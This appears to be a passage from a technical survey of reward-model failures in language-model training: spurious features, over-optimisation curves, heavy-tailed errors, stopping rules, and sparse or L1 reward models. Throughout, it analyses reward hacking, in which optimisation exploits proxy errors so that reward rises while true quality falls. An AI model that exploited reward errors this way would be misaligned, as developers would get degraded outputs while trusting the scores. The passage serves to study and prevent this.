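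This example depends on the distribution of the features. If the differences between two responses' features are normally distributed, μ remains proportional to Σθ* even when annotators always choose the better response, and the channels cancel again. Real features such as length and formatting are often far from normal, so the cancellation is probably inexact, but we can't infer from this alone how much weight remains.

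### Error that stays and error that shrinks

Spurious weight causes harm only when the relationship between the features changes. To study this, Moya and colleagues score a set of weights by the average of log σ(β·w·Δ), which is higher when the model is more confident in the right answers. They compare the score of the learned weights on deployment pairs with the best score that any allowed weights could reach there. The shortfall splits into two parts:

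- the *shift term*, which is the best possible score minus the score of the weights that unlimited training data would give;
- the *estimation term*, which is the score of those unlimited-data weights minus the score of the weights actually learned from n pairs.

The split is an identity, since the middle quantity cancels. Their second main theorem bounds the estimation term by G·Γ + (κ/2)·Γ², where

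Γ = 2β·√(2(d + log(1/δ))/n) + B·√λ.

G measures how steeply the deployment score slopes at the unlimited-data weights, and κ measures how much more strongly features may vary in deployment than could be detected from the training data. B is the largest allowed size of w, λ is the ridge penalty, and the bound fails with probability at most δ. Quadrupling the data halves the first part of Γ. The second part is the bias from the penalty, which shrinks only if λ does. The shift term doesn't depend on n, so more training pairs cannot reduce it.

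The theorem does not show that the shift term is large. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model in core features alone, in both training and deployment, the best weights are θ*/β in both settings. The shift term is then zero however the correlations change, provided that the cap B allows those weights.

With a noisy core feature, the shift term can be large. In the example with a noise variance of 0.25, the average squared error after the reversal is 1.15, which is worse than the 1.00 from predicting the same value for every response. The best weights for the reversed data would give 0.11, so the shift accounts for 1.05. Only part of that comes from relying on the spurious feature. A model that ignored the feature would have an error of 0.20, still 0.09 above the best possible, because the best weights for the reversed data use the new correlation.

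For small margins, there is a simple estimate of how the score changes. If the average lead of preferred responses on the core features stays the same, the change is about

(β/2) · (spurious weights) · (spurious lead in deployment − spurious lead in training).

A reward model's weight on a spurious feature does no harm if safe responses lead unsafe ones on that feature by as much in deployment as in training. If the lead disappears, the feature adds noise to the comparisons. For example, if safe responses hedge more than unsafe ones in training but equally in deployment, a model that has learned to reward hedging will underrate safe responses that are direct. If unsafe responses come to hedge more than safe ones, the lead reverses and the model may rate the unsafe ones higher. A full reversal lowers the average margin by twice as much as the lead disappearing. With several spurious features,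 the lead can also shift from one to another, and the damage depends on how far the new pattern opposes the learned weights.

The estimate explains why Moya and colleagues try to fix the problem by changing the kind of data rather than the amount. They add pairs of equally good responses with random labels. This changes the training distribution, and therefore the weights the model would learn from unlimited data.

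### Neural networks and a hotel adviser

To test whether the pattern holds outside linear models, Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network to score artificial responses. Each response had a hidden quality that determined the preferences. The network's inputs came from ten core features, ten spurious features that correlated with quality at 0.9, and one more spurious feature that served as a shortcut. A fixed random network scrambled these features before the scoring network received them.

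In the test, the spurious features conflicted with quality. The network's accuracy was around 25% with 2,000 training pairs and stayed there up to 128,000. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the network evidently followed the spurious features more than quality. Its accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality than on pairs where they conflicted.

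The settings suggest why more data made no difference. Each core feature had noise with a standard deviation of 1, while the shortcut had a multiplier of 6 and noise of only 0.15, so it tracked quality almost perfectly. If noise was added to the features, the shortcut supplied about 97% of the information about quality before the scrambling (measured by inverse noise variance), and the ten core features together supplied 0.6%. Even an ideal learner with unlimited data from this source would have relied on the shortcut. The noisy-feature calculation therefore predicts the flat accuracy, and the result does not show that correlation alone would have the same effect. The average of the core features would still have had a correlation of 0.95 with quality, and it would have stayed reliable in the test.

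The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. It read about a traveller and two hotels and had to say which hotel was the better choice. The true value of a hotel depended on price, distance, star rating and the amenities that mattered to that traveller. The descriptions also contained spurious details, such as the street number, the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees. In the training data, these details tracked true value almost perfectly, with a correlation strength of 0.99. After one pass of DPO over 5,000 pairs, the accuracy on 2,000 test pairs of each kind was:

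| Relation between spurious details and true value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As in training | 92.25% |
| Removed | 74.00% |
| Reversed | 64.20% |

The model was still 64% accurate when every spurious detail pointed the wrong way. This is better than chance, so it must have learned something about price, distance or stars. Accuracy in this reversed test also depended on position, at 55.7% for the first hotel and 72.8% for the second. In the test with the relation removed, the figures were 74.5% and 77.8%. Both are above the overall 74.0%, so the three figures cannot all describe the same set of pairs.

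The labels were all correct because they always favoured the hotel with the higher true value, instead of following the Bradley-Terry probabilities. To judge a hotel's value, the model had to combine several facts with the traveller's needs, while the lobby size was stated in the text. The model may therefore have had a noisy estimate of value alongside a precise spurious signal, or it may have learned the easier cue first and then training stopped after one pass. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also does not show that more data would fail to help a language model, because every untreated run used 5,000 pairs.

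### Changing the share of spurious pairs

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) studied a related question with larger models in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a planted pattern, then measured accuracy on ordinary questions. The tasks were school arithmetic, questions about a passage, and writing under constraints. They used nine planted patterns and three training methods, and trained 162 models in total.

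The methods were supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce the preferred responses; DPO; and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from responses marked individually as good or bad. Some patterns were markers, such as a date or the word "number", that appeared in every affected correct answer and in no wrong answers. Others narrowed the range of correct answers, for example by keeping every sum between 1 and 5. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three model sizes, first with 10% and then with 90% of the data affected.

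| Task and pattern | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, marker word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 80.2% → 80.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
| Arithmetic, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 80.0% → 75.1% | 78.7% → 77.9% |
| Passage, marker word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 31.1% → 30.6% | 30.5% → 30.7% |
| Passage, date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 30.4% → 31.7% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
| Passage, answer found late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.2% → 29.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% |
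| Passage, every answer is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 30.9% → 28.4% |
| Writing, three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 38.4% → 39.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% |

The other two writing tasks are hardly informative, since most of the models scored close to zero at both levels.

Marker words and dates made almost no difference to any method's accuracy. Narrowing the training data caused the collapses in accuracy. Models trained mostly on "no answer" examples often failed on questions that had answers, and the effect was worst for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT did better than the preference methods on most of the passage tasks but much worse in arithmetic, so Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task.

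These results are only weak evidence that the model gave the marker little weight. A model that adds an unnecessary date to a correct answer still gets credit, and none of the tests made the marker a sign of a wrong answer, so the model could have given it a large weight without losing any accuracy. The 10% condition is not a clean baseline either, because the pairs without the marker provide no information about its weight. A marker that appears in a tenth of the pairs, always in the correct answer, is as reliable where it appears as one that appears in nine-tenths of them.

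Some markers may not have been spurious. In the example Shuieh and colleagues give for the date pattern, the question is when a motorcycle racer made his championship debut, so a good answer has to include a date.

The methods also differed in the amount of training, not only in the loss function. SFT made three passes over the data while DPO made one, and SFT's learning rate was nearly seven times DPO's. DPO's accuracy may have held steady partly because DPO changed the models less.

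## How optimisation turns a small reward error into a failure

Whether a reward model that puts some weight on spurious features is safe to optimise depends on how far the policy moves and how good the highest-scoring responses really are. Under the simplest assumptions, that weight slows progress but does no other harm.

### When spurious weight only wastes effort

We assume that proxy reward and true reward are jointly normal across the reference policy's responses to one prompt, as happens when both are linear in normally distributed features. We measure each reward in standard deviations and write corr for the correlation between them.

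The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(proxy/β) and rescales. For a normal distribution, this moves the average without changing the spread. The average proxy reward rises by 1/β and the average true reward by corr/β. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread is half the squared distance between their averages, or 1/(2β²) here. Therefore

proxy gain = √(2·KL) and true gain = corr · √(2·KL).

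With a correlation of 0.6 between the proxy and the true reward and a KL divergence of 8 nats, the proxy gains 4 standard deviations and the true reward gains 2.4. If the core and spurious features are independent, a correlation of 0.6 means the spurious weight is a third larger than the core weight. Even then, the policy gets 60% of the improvement a perfect reward model would have produced.

Aouad and colleagues prove that when rewards are normally distributed, no policy can raise the average reward by more than √(2·KL) standard deviations. For any positive number t, a standard inequality limits the gain to KL/t + t/2, which is smallest at t = √(2·KL), where it equals √(2·KL). Best-of-n comes close to this limit. At a KL of 8 nats, which corresponds to about 8,100 responses, the limit is 4 standard deviations, and the best of that many normal draws averages 3.8 standard deviations above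 the mean.

Under these assumptions, even a reward model that scores only length would improve accuracy. If length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.5, accuracy rises by 2 standard deviations at 8 nats. This works because the optimal policy reweights responses that the reference policy already produces, and the longer ones tend to be more accurate. The formula would not apply to a policy that learned to pad its answers.

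Best-of-n and the optimal KL-regularised policy both choose between responses by proxy score alone, so the true reward they obtain depends on how the average true reward of the reference policy's responses changes with proxy score. If this average rises across the whole range of scores, more optimisation never lowers true reward. True reward can fall only if the average declines somewhere among the high scores. Such scores are rare under the reference policy, so the overall correlation between proxy and true reward gives little information about them.

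### A cost that grows with the feature

One way to get a downturn is for a spurious feature to become harmful in large amounts, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Suppose that true reward is accuracy − c·length², that both features are independent and normal, and that the proxy has a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy and 0.8 with length. Under the optimal policy, the change in true reward is

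0.6·s − 0.64·c·s², where s = √(2·KL).

| KL (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain, c = 0 | True gain, c = 0.1 | True gain, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.38 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.30 | −1.01 |
| 32 | 8 | 4.8 | 0.70 | −3.39 |

With c = 0.1, true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 11 nats from the reference policy. At this value of c, the penalty accounts for only 2% of the variation in true reward among the reference policy's responses, so annotators comparing those responses would hardly notice it.

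The peak's position depends strongly on the spurious weight. If the proxy's correlation with length were 0.2 instead of 0.8, the peak for c = 0.2 would move from under 3 nats to about 1,900. A small weight on length is therefore harmless in this model at any realistic KL. It becomes dangerous if the harm from length rises more steeply than the square of length, or if the policy can produce extreme values of the feature more easily than a normal distribution implies. Tien and colleagues' spinning robot arm is an example of the second case.

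### The measurements of 2022

Gao and colleagues were the first to fit formulas to this rise and fall. They replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, and recorded the gold score during optimisation.

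Write d for √KL, and a and b for two fitted constants. Their formulas for the gold gain were

- best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how soon it turns. The whole gain is gone at four times the KL of the peak under the best-of-n formula, and at about 7.4 times under the other. Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trial, but they settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

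The best-of-n formula has the same form as the quadratic-cost calculation, so a growing cost is a plausible explanation, though other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. Reinforcement learning followed a different formula, which is odd because the calculation describes the policy that KL-regularised reinforcement learning is supposed to approach. However, most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, and they used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. At equal proxy scores, the two looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

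Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given KL distance and had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Lambert, by contrast, writes in his textbook that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, so those settings may explain the disagreement.

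Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score began to fall later. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

The effect of dataset size was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and a smaller decline, but no simple formula described how a and b changed. Training for four passes over the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. In this setting, the proxies were limited by too little information, not by too little training.

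Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate how much it helps to collect fresh comparisons during training. If a developer retrains the reward model k times at equal distances, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which they did not test.

The gold model limits what these experiments can show about spurious features. It uses the GPT-3 architecture, as do the proxies, and the experiments treat its scores as correct even when they are wrong. If it scored answers higher for being longer, the extra length would have counted as a real improvement.

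### How much optimisation the data can support

In 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of preference pairs, n, from 600 to 300,000. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, and recorded the highest gold score it reached. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log n), a pattern Gao and colleagues had not found.

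For the smallest proxy, a formula in √(log n) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for log n, 80.3% for √n and 57.1% for n. The experiment therefore shows that returns diminish sharply, but it barely separates √(log n) from log n. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, log n fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. Each prompt supplied 300 pairs, so larger datasets also had more prompts, and the results do not show whether the number of pairs or the number of prompts mattered.

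Their theory limits the gain of any policy to

σ·√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pn)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because n pairs contain at most 2n responses, and the theory assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about any response outside it. A policy can then do no better than pick the best relevant response among those compared. In practice, this would mean letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the dataset, by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase.

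That assumption rules out spurious features. Real reward models use shared features to generalise from compared responses to new ones, and the proxies in the experiment had to do the same because the test prompts were new. The theory also doesn't predict a decline in true reward. The proxy in its proof is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so the proxy's average equals the average true reward whatever the policy does. Extra optimisation then brings no further gain but doesn't lower true reward.

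Several experiments, including the 2024 work on direct alignment algorithms, support the initial growth with √KL and the later fall. Aouad and colleagues fitted only the height of the peak, so their results do not establish the shape of the decline. They leave tests with human judges and with trained policies to future work.

### Heavy-tailed errors

True reward can also stall because a few responses have enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study proxies of the form true reward plus error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

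e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A theorem shows that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite average, then for any target, however high, and any positive KL limit, however small, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target while staying within the limit.

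The proof constructs such a policy by making extreme responses slightly more common. Suppose that the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³. Rewards above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this to 10⁻⁵ increases the average reward by at least 10, at a KL cost of about

10⁻⁵ · log(10⁻⁵ / 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 0.0003 nats.

With normally distributed rewards, the same KL would allow a gain of only 0.02 standard deviations. Achieving a given gain through still more extreme responses takes even less KL when rewards are heavy-tailed, but more when they are normal, because extreme values of a normal distribution become rare too quickly.

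If true reward is not heavy-tailed, its average can hardly change when KL divergence from the reference policy is close to zero. Almost all of the proxy's gain is then error, and the policy is no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although in their theorem true reward only falls back to the reference policy's level.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. With a fixed penalty β, Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to both grow large. They worry more about developers who adjust the penalty to hold KL at a chosen value. A policy can then give up quality to free some KL and use it to make its rare errors more extreme, which raises its proxy reward.

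Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. The distribution of the larger model's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

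Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one was so improbable that a policy producing it just 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats, yet the policy's average reward would rise by only about 0.02, which is far from catastrophic. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed total reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. A reward based on something like trading profits could well be heavy-tailed.

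A bounded reward would prevent the problem in principle, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it can create another problem when true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

If reward errors were light-tailed and independent of true reward, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured would not occur. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors were not independent, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. One of their examples shows how much independence matters. True reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Mediocre responses, with true rewards between −1 and 1, have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. The error averages zero at every level of true reward.

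At a proxy score of 2, the average true reward works out at 0.88. At a score of 4 it is only 0.29, because nearly every response with that score is a mediocre one with a lucky error. At much higher scores it creeps up towards 1 and no further. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among mediocre responses the better ones need less luck, so they dominate in the end.)

### A rare response with the highest score

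Small reward errors can cause a collapse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the probability that an output is acceptable plus 0.4 times a spurious score.

| Output | Reference probability | Acceptability | Spurious score | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
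| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the reference policy, proxy reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88. Outputs 1 and 2 account for almost all of the responses, and the proxy ranks those two correctly. But output 3 has the highest proxy reward and the lowest acceptability, so the relationship reverses at the top. Gans calculates the two ends of the process, the reference policy and the limit of β = 0. The optimal-policy formula fills in the rest:

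| β | KL (nats) | Share of output 3 | Average proxy reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 0.64 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces output 2 with output 1, which is a real improvement. Once output 2 is gone, optimisation can raise the proxy reward further only by replacing output 1 with output 3. The proxy reward then rises by 0.02 while acceptability falls by more than half. A developer watching the proxy reward would see that it had almost levelled off.

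Gans also derives the spurious score's general effect on the policy. Under the optimal policy, outputs of a given quality gain probability according to the average of exp(0.4 × spurious score/β) over those outputs. When β is small, a few outputs with very high spurious scores dominate that average. A spurious feature can therefore look harmless on average at every level of quality and still determine the outcome of strong optimisation.

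### When a low average error is enough

Held-out tests are poor at ruling out a large reward error on a single response because they average the error over the reference policy's outputs. If the average absolute error is ε and a response has probability p under the reference policy, the error on that response can be as large as ε/p.

If a response has a probability of e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000, and the proxy overrates it by 5 standard deviations, this adds only 0.0017 standard deviations to the average error. A held-out set of 2,000 responses has about an even chance of not containing that response. Yet a policy with a KL budget of 8 nats can produce it every time.

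If every response had at least some minimum reference probability, a low average error would be enough, because a policy that always produced the response with the highest proxy reward would fall short of the best response by at most ε divided by that minimum. This bound doesn't help with language models, since the sequence that Kwa and colleagues found in their search had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, and no measurable error rate is small enough to compensate for that.

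A useful guarantee has to limit both the KL and the tail of the errors. Suppose errors are normal under the reference policy, with a standard deviation of σₑ. The inequality that gave the √(2·KL) ceiling also applies to errors, so no policy's average error can be more than σₑ·√(2·KL) above or below the reference policy's. The policy with the highest proxy reward within a KL budget therefore has a true reward at most 2·σₑ·√(2·KL) below the best that the budget allows. With σₑ = 0.1 and 8 nats, this shortfall is at most 0.8, compared with a possible gain of 4 if true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The bound holds even if errors depend on true reward.

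Errors with longer tails weaken the guarantee. An error proportional to the square of a normal feature, like the harm from length described above, can grow in proportion to KL. It eventually overtakes a true gain that grows with √KL, so true reward falls. If the error is heavy-tailed, KL does not limit how large it can grow.

### The geometry of a decline, and when to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain the decline without assuming anything about tails. They consider tasks with finitely many states and actions, and describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. A policy's expected reward is linear in the frequencies, so every reward function corresponds to a direction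 in this space.

Suppose the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90°. A policy that starts inside the polytope and moves in the proxy's direction also gains true reward. When it reaches a face, it can't go any further in that direction, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the true reward points due east and the proxy points 53° north of east, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The policy moves one unit in the proxy's direction and gains 0.6 in true reward. It then reaches a wall that runs 30° west of north. Moving one unit along the wall raises the proxy by another 0.39 but lowers the true reward by 0.5. The reward model's error is the same in both steps. In the normal case, the true reward doesn't decline because there are no walls.

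Karwowski and colleagues tested how optimising a proxy reward affects the true reward in grid worlds and other small simulated environments. They made the proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in different proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward fell at some point as optimisation increased. Since the proxies were artificial, this percentage is not an estimate of how often learned reward models fail.

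The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose a developer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A step is certain not to reduce the true reward only if the angle between the step and the proxy is at most 90° − θ. Equivalently, the developer should stop once

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector).

In the flat example, sin θ is 0.8. The first step gains 1 per unit, which is above 0.8, so it is safe. The second gains 0.39, which is below 0.8, so the rule stops the policy at the wall.

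In the experiments, this rule prevented every decline. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it is designed for the worst true reward within the angle. For many other true rewards, further optimisation would have been an improvement. If the developer's value of θ is too small, the rule can fail to prevent a decline. Estimating the frequencies also takes a lot of computation in large environments, and Karwowski and colleagues did not try the rule on language models.

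The angle can differ greatly from the correlation that a developer would measure on the reference policy's responses. In Gans's example, the possible policies form a triangle with one output at each corner. The angle between proxy reward and acceptability in this triangle is exactly 90°, even though their correlation under the reference policy is 0.88. The angle does not depend on how rare output 3 is. Moving straight in the proxy's direction from the reference policy would leave acceptability at 0.743 until the probability of output 2 reached zero, and the stopping rule would end the run there without any improvement. KL-regularised optimisation instead multiplies probabilities, so output 3 grows slowly from its initial 2%, and acceptability rises to 0.861 before it falls.

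## Whether sparsity reduces the problem

In Gans's example, the worst output won because the reward model gave weight to a spurious score. A reward model that used only acceptability would have ranked all three outputs correctly. Sparsity promises something similar without anyone having to name the spurious features, because a reward model that may use only a few features has to leave most of them out. The argument has four premises:

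1. People judge responses by a small number of features.
2. The language model's internal representation contains those features separately.
3. Selection methods such as L1 regularisation keep those features and drop the rest.
4. A reward model that weights fewer features gives a policy fewer ways to raise its score without improving its responses.

### Few features, separately represented

The short lists of features that Movva and colleagues extracted from preference datasets are good evidence that a few features explain much of what annotators choose. But some of those features, such as headings and bold text, may have little to do with quality. The lists also differ between datasets. If people judge each kind of prompt by five features, and these hardly overlap from one kind to another, a reward model that serves 100 kinds of prompt needs nearly 500 features, even though each judgement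 depends on only five.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features that a language model represents separately. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used these features to build a reward model on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They counted how often each feature was active in preferred and in rejected responses, then kept the 128 most skewed towards preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal representation, so they measured how far each response pointed along these 256 directions and trained a small network on the results, using about 1,000 preference pairs. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from two safety datasets and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

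| Input to the reward model | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Whole internal representation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Selecting the directions improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points over random directions. Information about preferences therefore seems to be spread across many directions in the representation. Accuracy also fell when Liu and colleagues kept fewer than 128 features on each side.

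*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) provides evidence that autoencoders do separate some troublesome features. The researchers altered preference pairs in ways meant to preserve the meaning, and kept the pairs on which the reward model's preference reversed. In one kind of alteration, GPT-4o paraphrased the words that most affected the score. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better response and a phrase such as "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse one. They then trained classifiers to distinguish altered pairs from originals.

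For one reward model with 8 billion parameters, a classifier using raw activations detected paraphrased pairs with 50.9% accuracy, close to guessing. With autoencoder features, accuracy was 94.6%. For added phrases, accuracy was 68.9% with raw activations and 93.9% with autoencoder features. The classifiers learned from examples of each alteration, so the result shows that the features can be separated once someone knows what to look for.

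Using a sparse autoencoder doesn't make a reward model sparse. Only a few of the autoencoder's features are active in any one response, but the reward model could still give weight to all of them.

### One core feature among thousands

Selection works well when one core feature is cleanly represented and thousands of others are unrelated to quality. Suppose there are 2,048 independent features, the difference in each feature between paired responses has unit variance, and the core feature's difference has a correlation of 0.5 with the labels. An ordinary linear regression on 10,000 pairs gives the core feature a weight of about 0.5 and each irrelevant feature a weight of about 0.01 in size. Together, the 2,047 irrelevant features supply about 44% of the variance in the score, so the score's correlation with the core feature is only 0.75.

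The largest chance correlation in a dataset of this size is about 0.04, as calculated earlier, so an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 removes every irrelevant feature. It also reduces the core weight from 0.5 to 0.4, but this changes only the scale of the scores. Responses are now ranked exactly by the core feature. If rewards are normally distributed and true reward equals the core feature, a policy optimised against the regression without the L1 penalty gets 75% of the gain available from a perfect reward model. Adding the penalty to the regression raises this to 100% at the same KL divergence.

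With 1,000 pairs, the regression no longer has a unique solution, but selection still works because the largest chance correlation is only 0.12. Selection would fail if the core feature's correlation with the labels were that weak.

### A noisy core feature and a precise spurious one

The result changes if a spurious feature carries real information about the labels. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 0.25, the reward model receives a noisy version of the core feature and an exact version of a spurious feature whose correlation with the core feature is 0.9. The table shows the correlation between predicted and true value for four least-squares models trained on unlimited data, before and after the link between the two features reverses.

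| Features used | Training | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Spurious feature only | 0.900 | −0.900 |
| Both, no penalty | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| Both, L1 penalty of 0.5 | 0.94 | −0.19 |

A method limited to one feature will choose the spurious one, because its training correlation is 0.900 and the core feature's is 0.894. When the spurious correlation reverses, this model ranks responses almost backwards. The two-feature model also fails, but the core feature offsets most of the damage. L1 regularisation is less drastic than a one-feature limit. With both features scaled to unit variance, it drops only the core feature when λ is between 0.87 and 0.90, and drops both above 0.90. A penalty of 0.5 hardly changes the model's correlation in training but makes it worse after the reversal.

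The outcome depends on how accurately the model measures the core feature. If the noise variance is 0.1, the core feature alone has a correlation of 0.95 with true value, so selection keeps it and drops the spurious one. The one-feature model then stays at 0.95 after the reversal, while the two-feature model falls to 0.84. Above a noise variance of about 0.23, selection keeps the spurious feature instead, so a strict limit on the number of features makes the reward model fail after the reversal.

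More data doesn't help the selection here, because the spurious feature really is the better predictor of the labels, and a larger dataset makes the method more likely to identify it as such. Suppose the labels have a correlation of 0.5 with true value. The spurious feature then predicts them better than the other feature in about 56% of datasets with 1,000 pairs, and in about 95% of datasets with 100,000 pairs.

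### What L1 regularisation selects

Even if the model represents every core feature exactly, L1 regularisation can keep spurious ones. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, studied when the lasso finds the right set of features as data accumulate. The answer is nearly equivalent to the irrepresentable condition, which every feature j outside the core set has to satisfy:

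|cⱼ · C⁻¹ · sign(θ*)| < 1.

Here C holds the correlations among the core features, cⱼ holds the correlations between feature j and each core feature, and sign(θ*) is +1 for each core feature people like and −1 for each one they dislike. If we predict feature j from the core features by linear regression, flip the signs of the coefficients on the features people dislike, and add up all the coefficients, the total has to lie between −1 and 1.

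With one core feature, a correlation of 0.9 satisfies the condition, and a suitable λ removes the spurious feature. With two core features, much weaker correlations can violate it. Suppose true reward is accuracy plus completeness, which are independent, and length has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The total is 1.2. Length also has a covariance of 1.2 with true reward, compared with 1 for either core feature, so it is the first feature to gain weight as λ falls. With unlimited data, a least-squares lasso gives these weights:

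| λ | Accuracy | Completeness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

No value of the penalty λ selects accuracy and completeness without also selecting length. But when λ is below 0.7, the weight on length is about 0.71λ, so it becomes negligible if the developer reduces λ as the dataset grows. The condition concerns which features are selected, and a selected feature can have very little weight. Developers with small datasets need a larger λ, so their reward models will give length more weight.

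The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of core features rises. If there are 20 independent core features and answers that are better on each one tend to be longer, an average correlation of 0.05 with length is enough to violate it.

The lasso can select irrelevant features even when all the features are independent. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent features, 200 of which had the same large effect on the outcome. There was little noise, and ranking the features by their unregularised weights would almost certainly have put the 200 real ones at the top. But in one run, the lasso had selected nine irrelevant features by the time it had found half of the real ones, and 19% of its selections were false by the time it had found all 200. Over 100 runs, it selected an average of only 32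 real features before the first irrelevant one.

Su and colleagues attribute this to shrinkage. The penalty makes the weights of the selected features too small, which leaves part of their effect unexplained. The unexplained part acts like noise, and some irrelevant features correlate with it by chance. If each of k core weights is too small by about λ, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of about λ√k. An irrelevant feature enters when its covariance with that part exceeds λ, which requires a chance covariance about √(n/k) standard deviations above zero.

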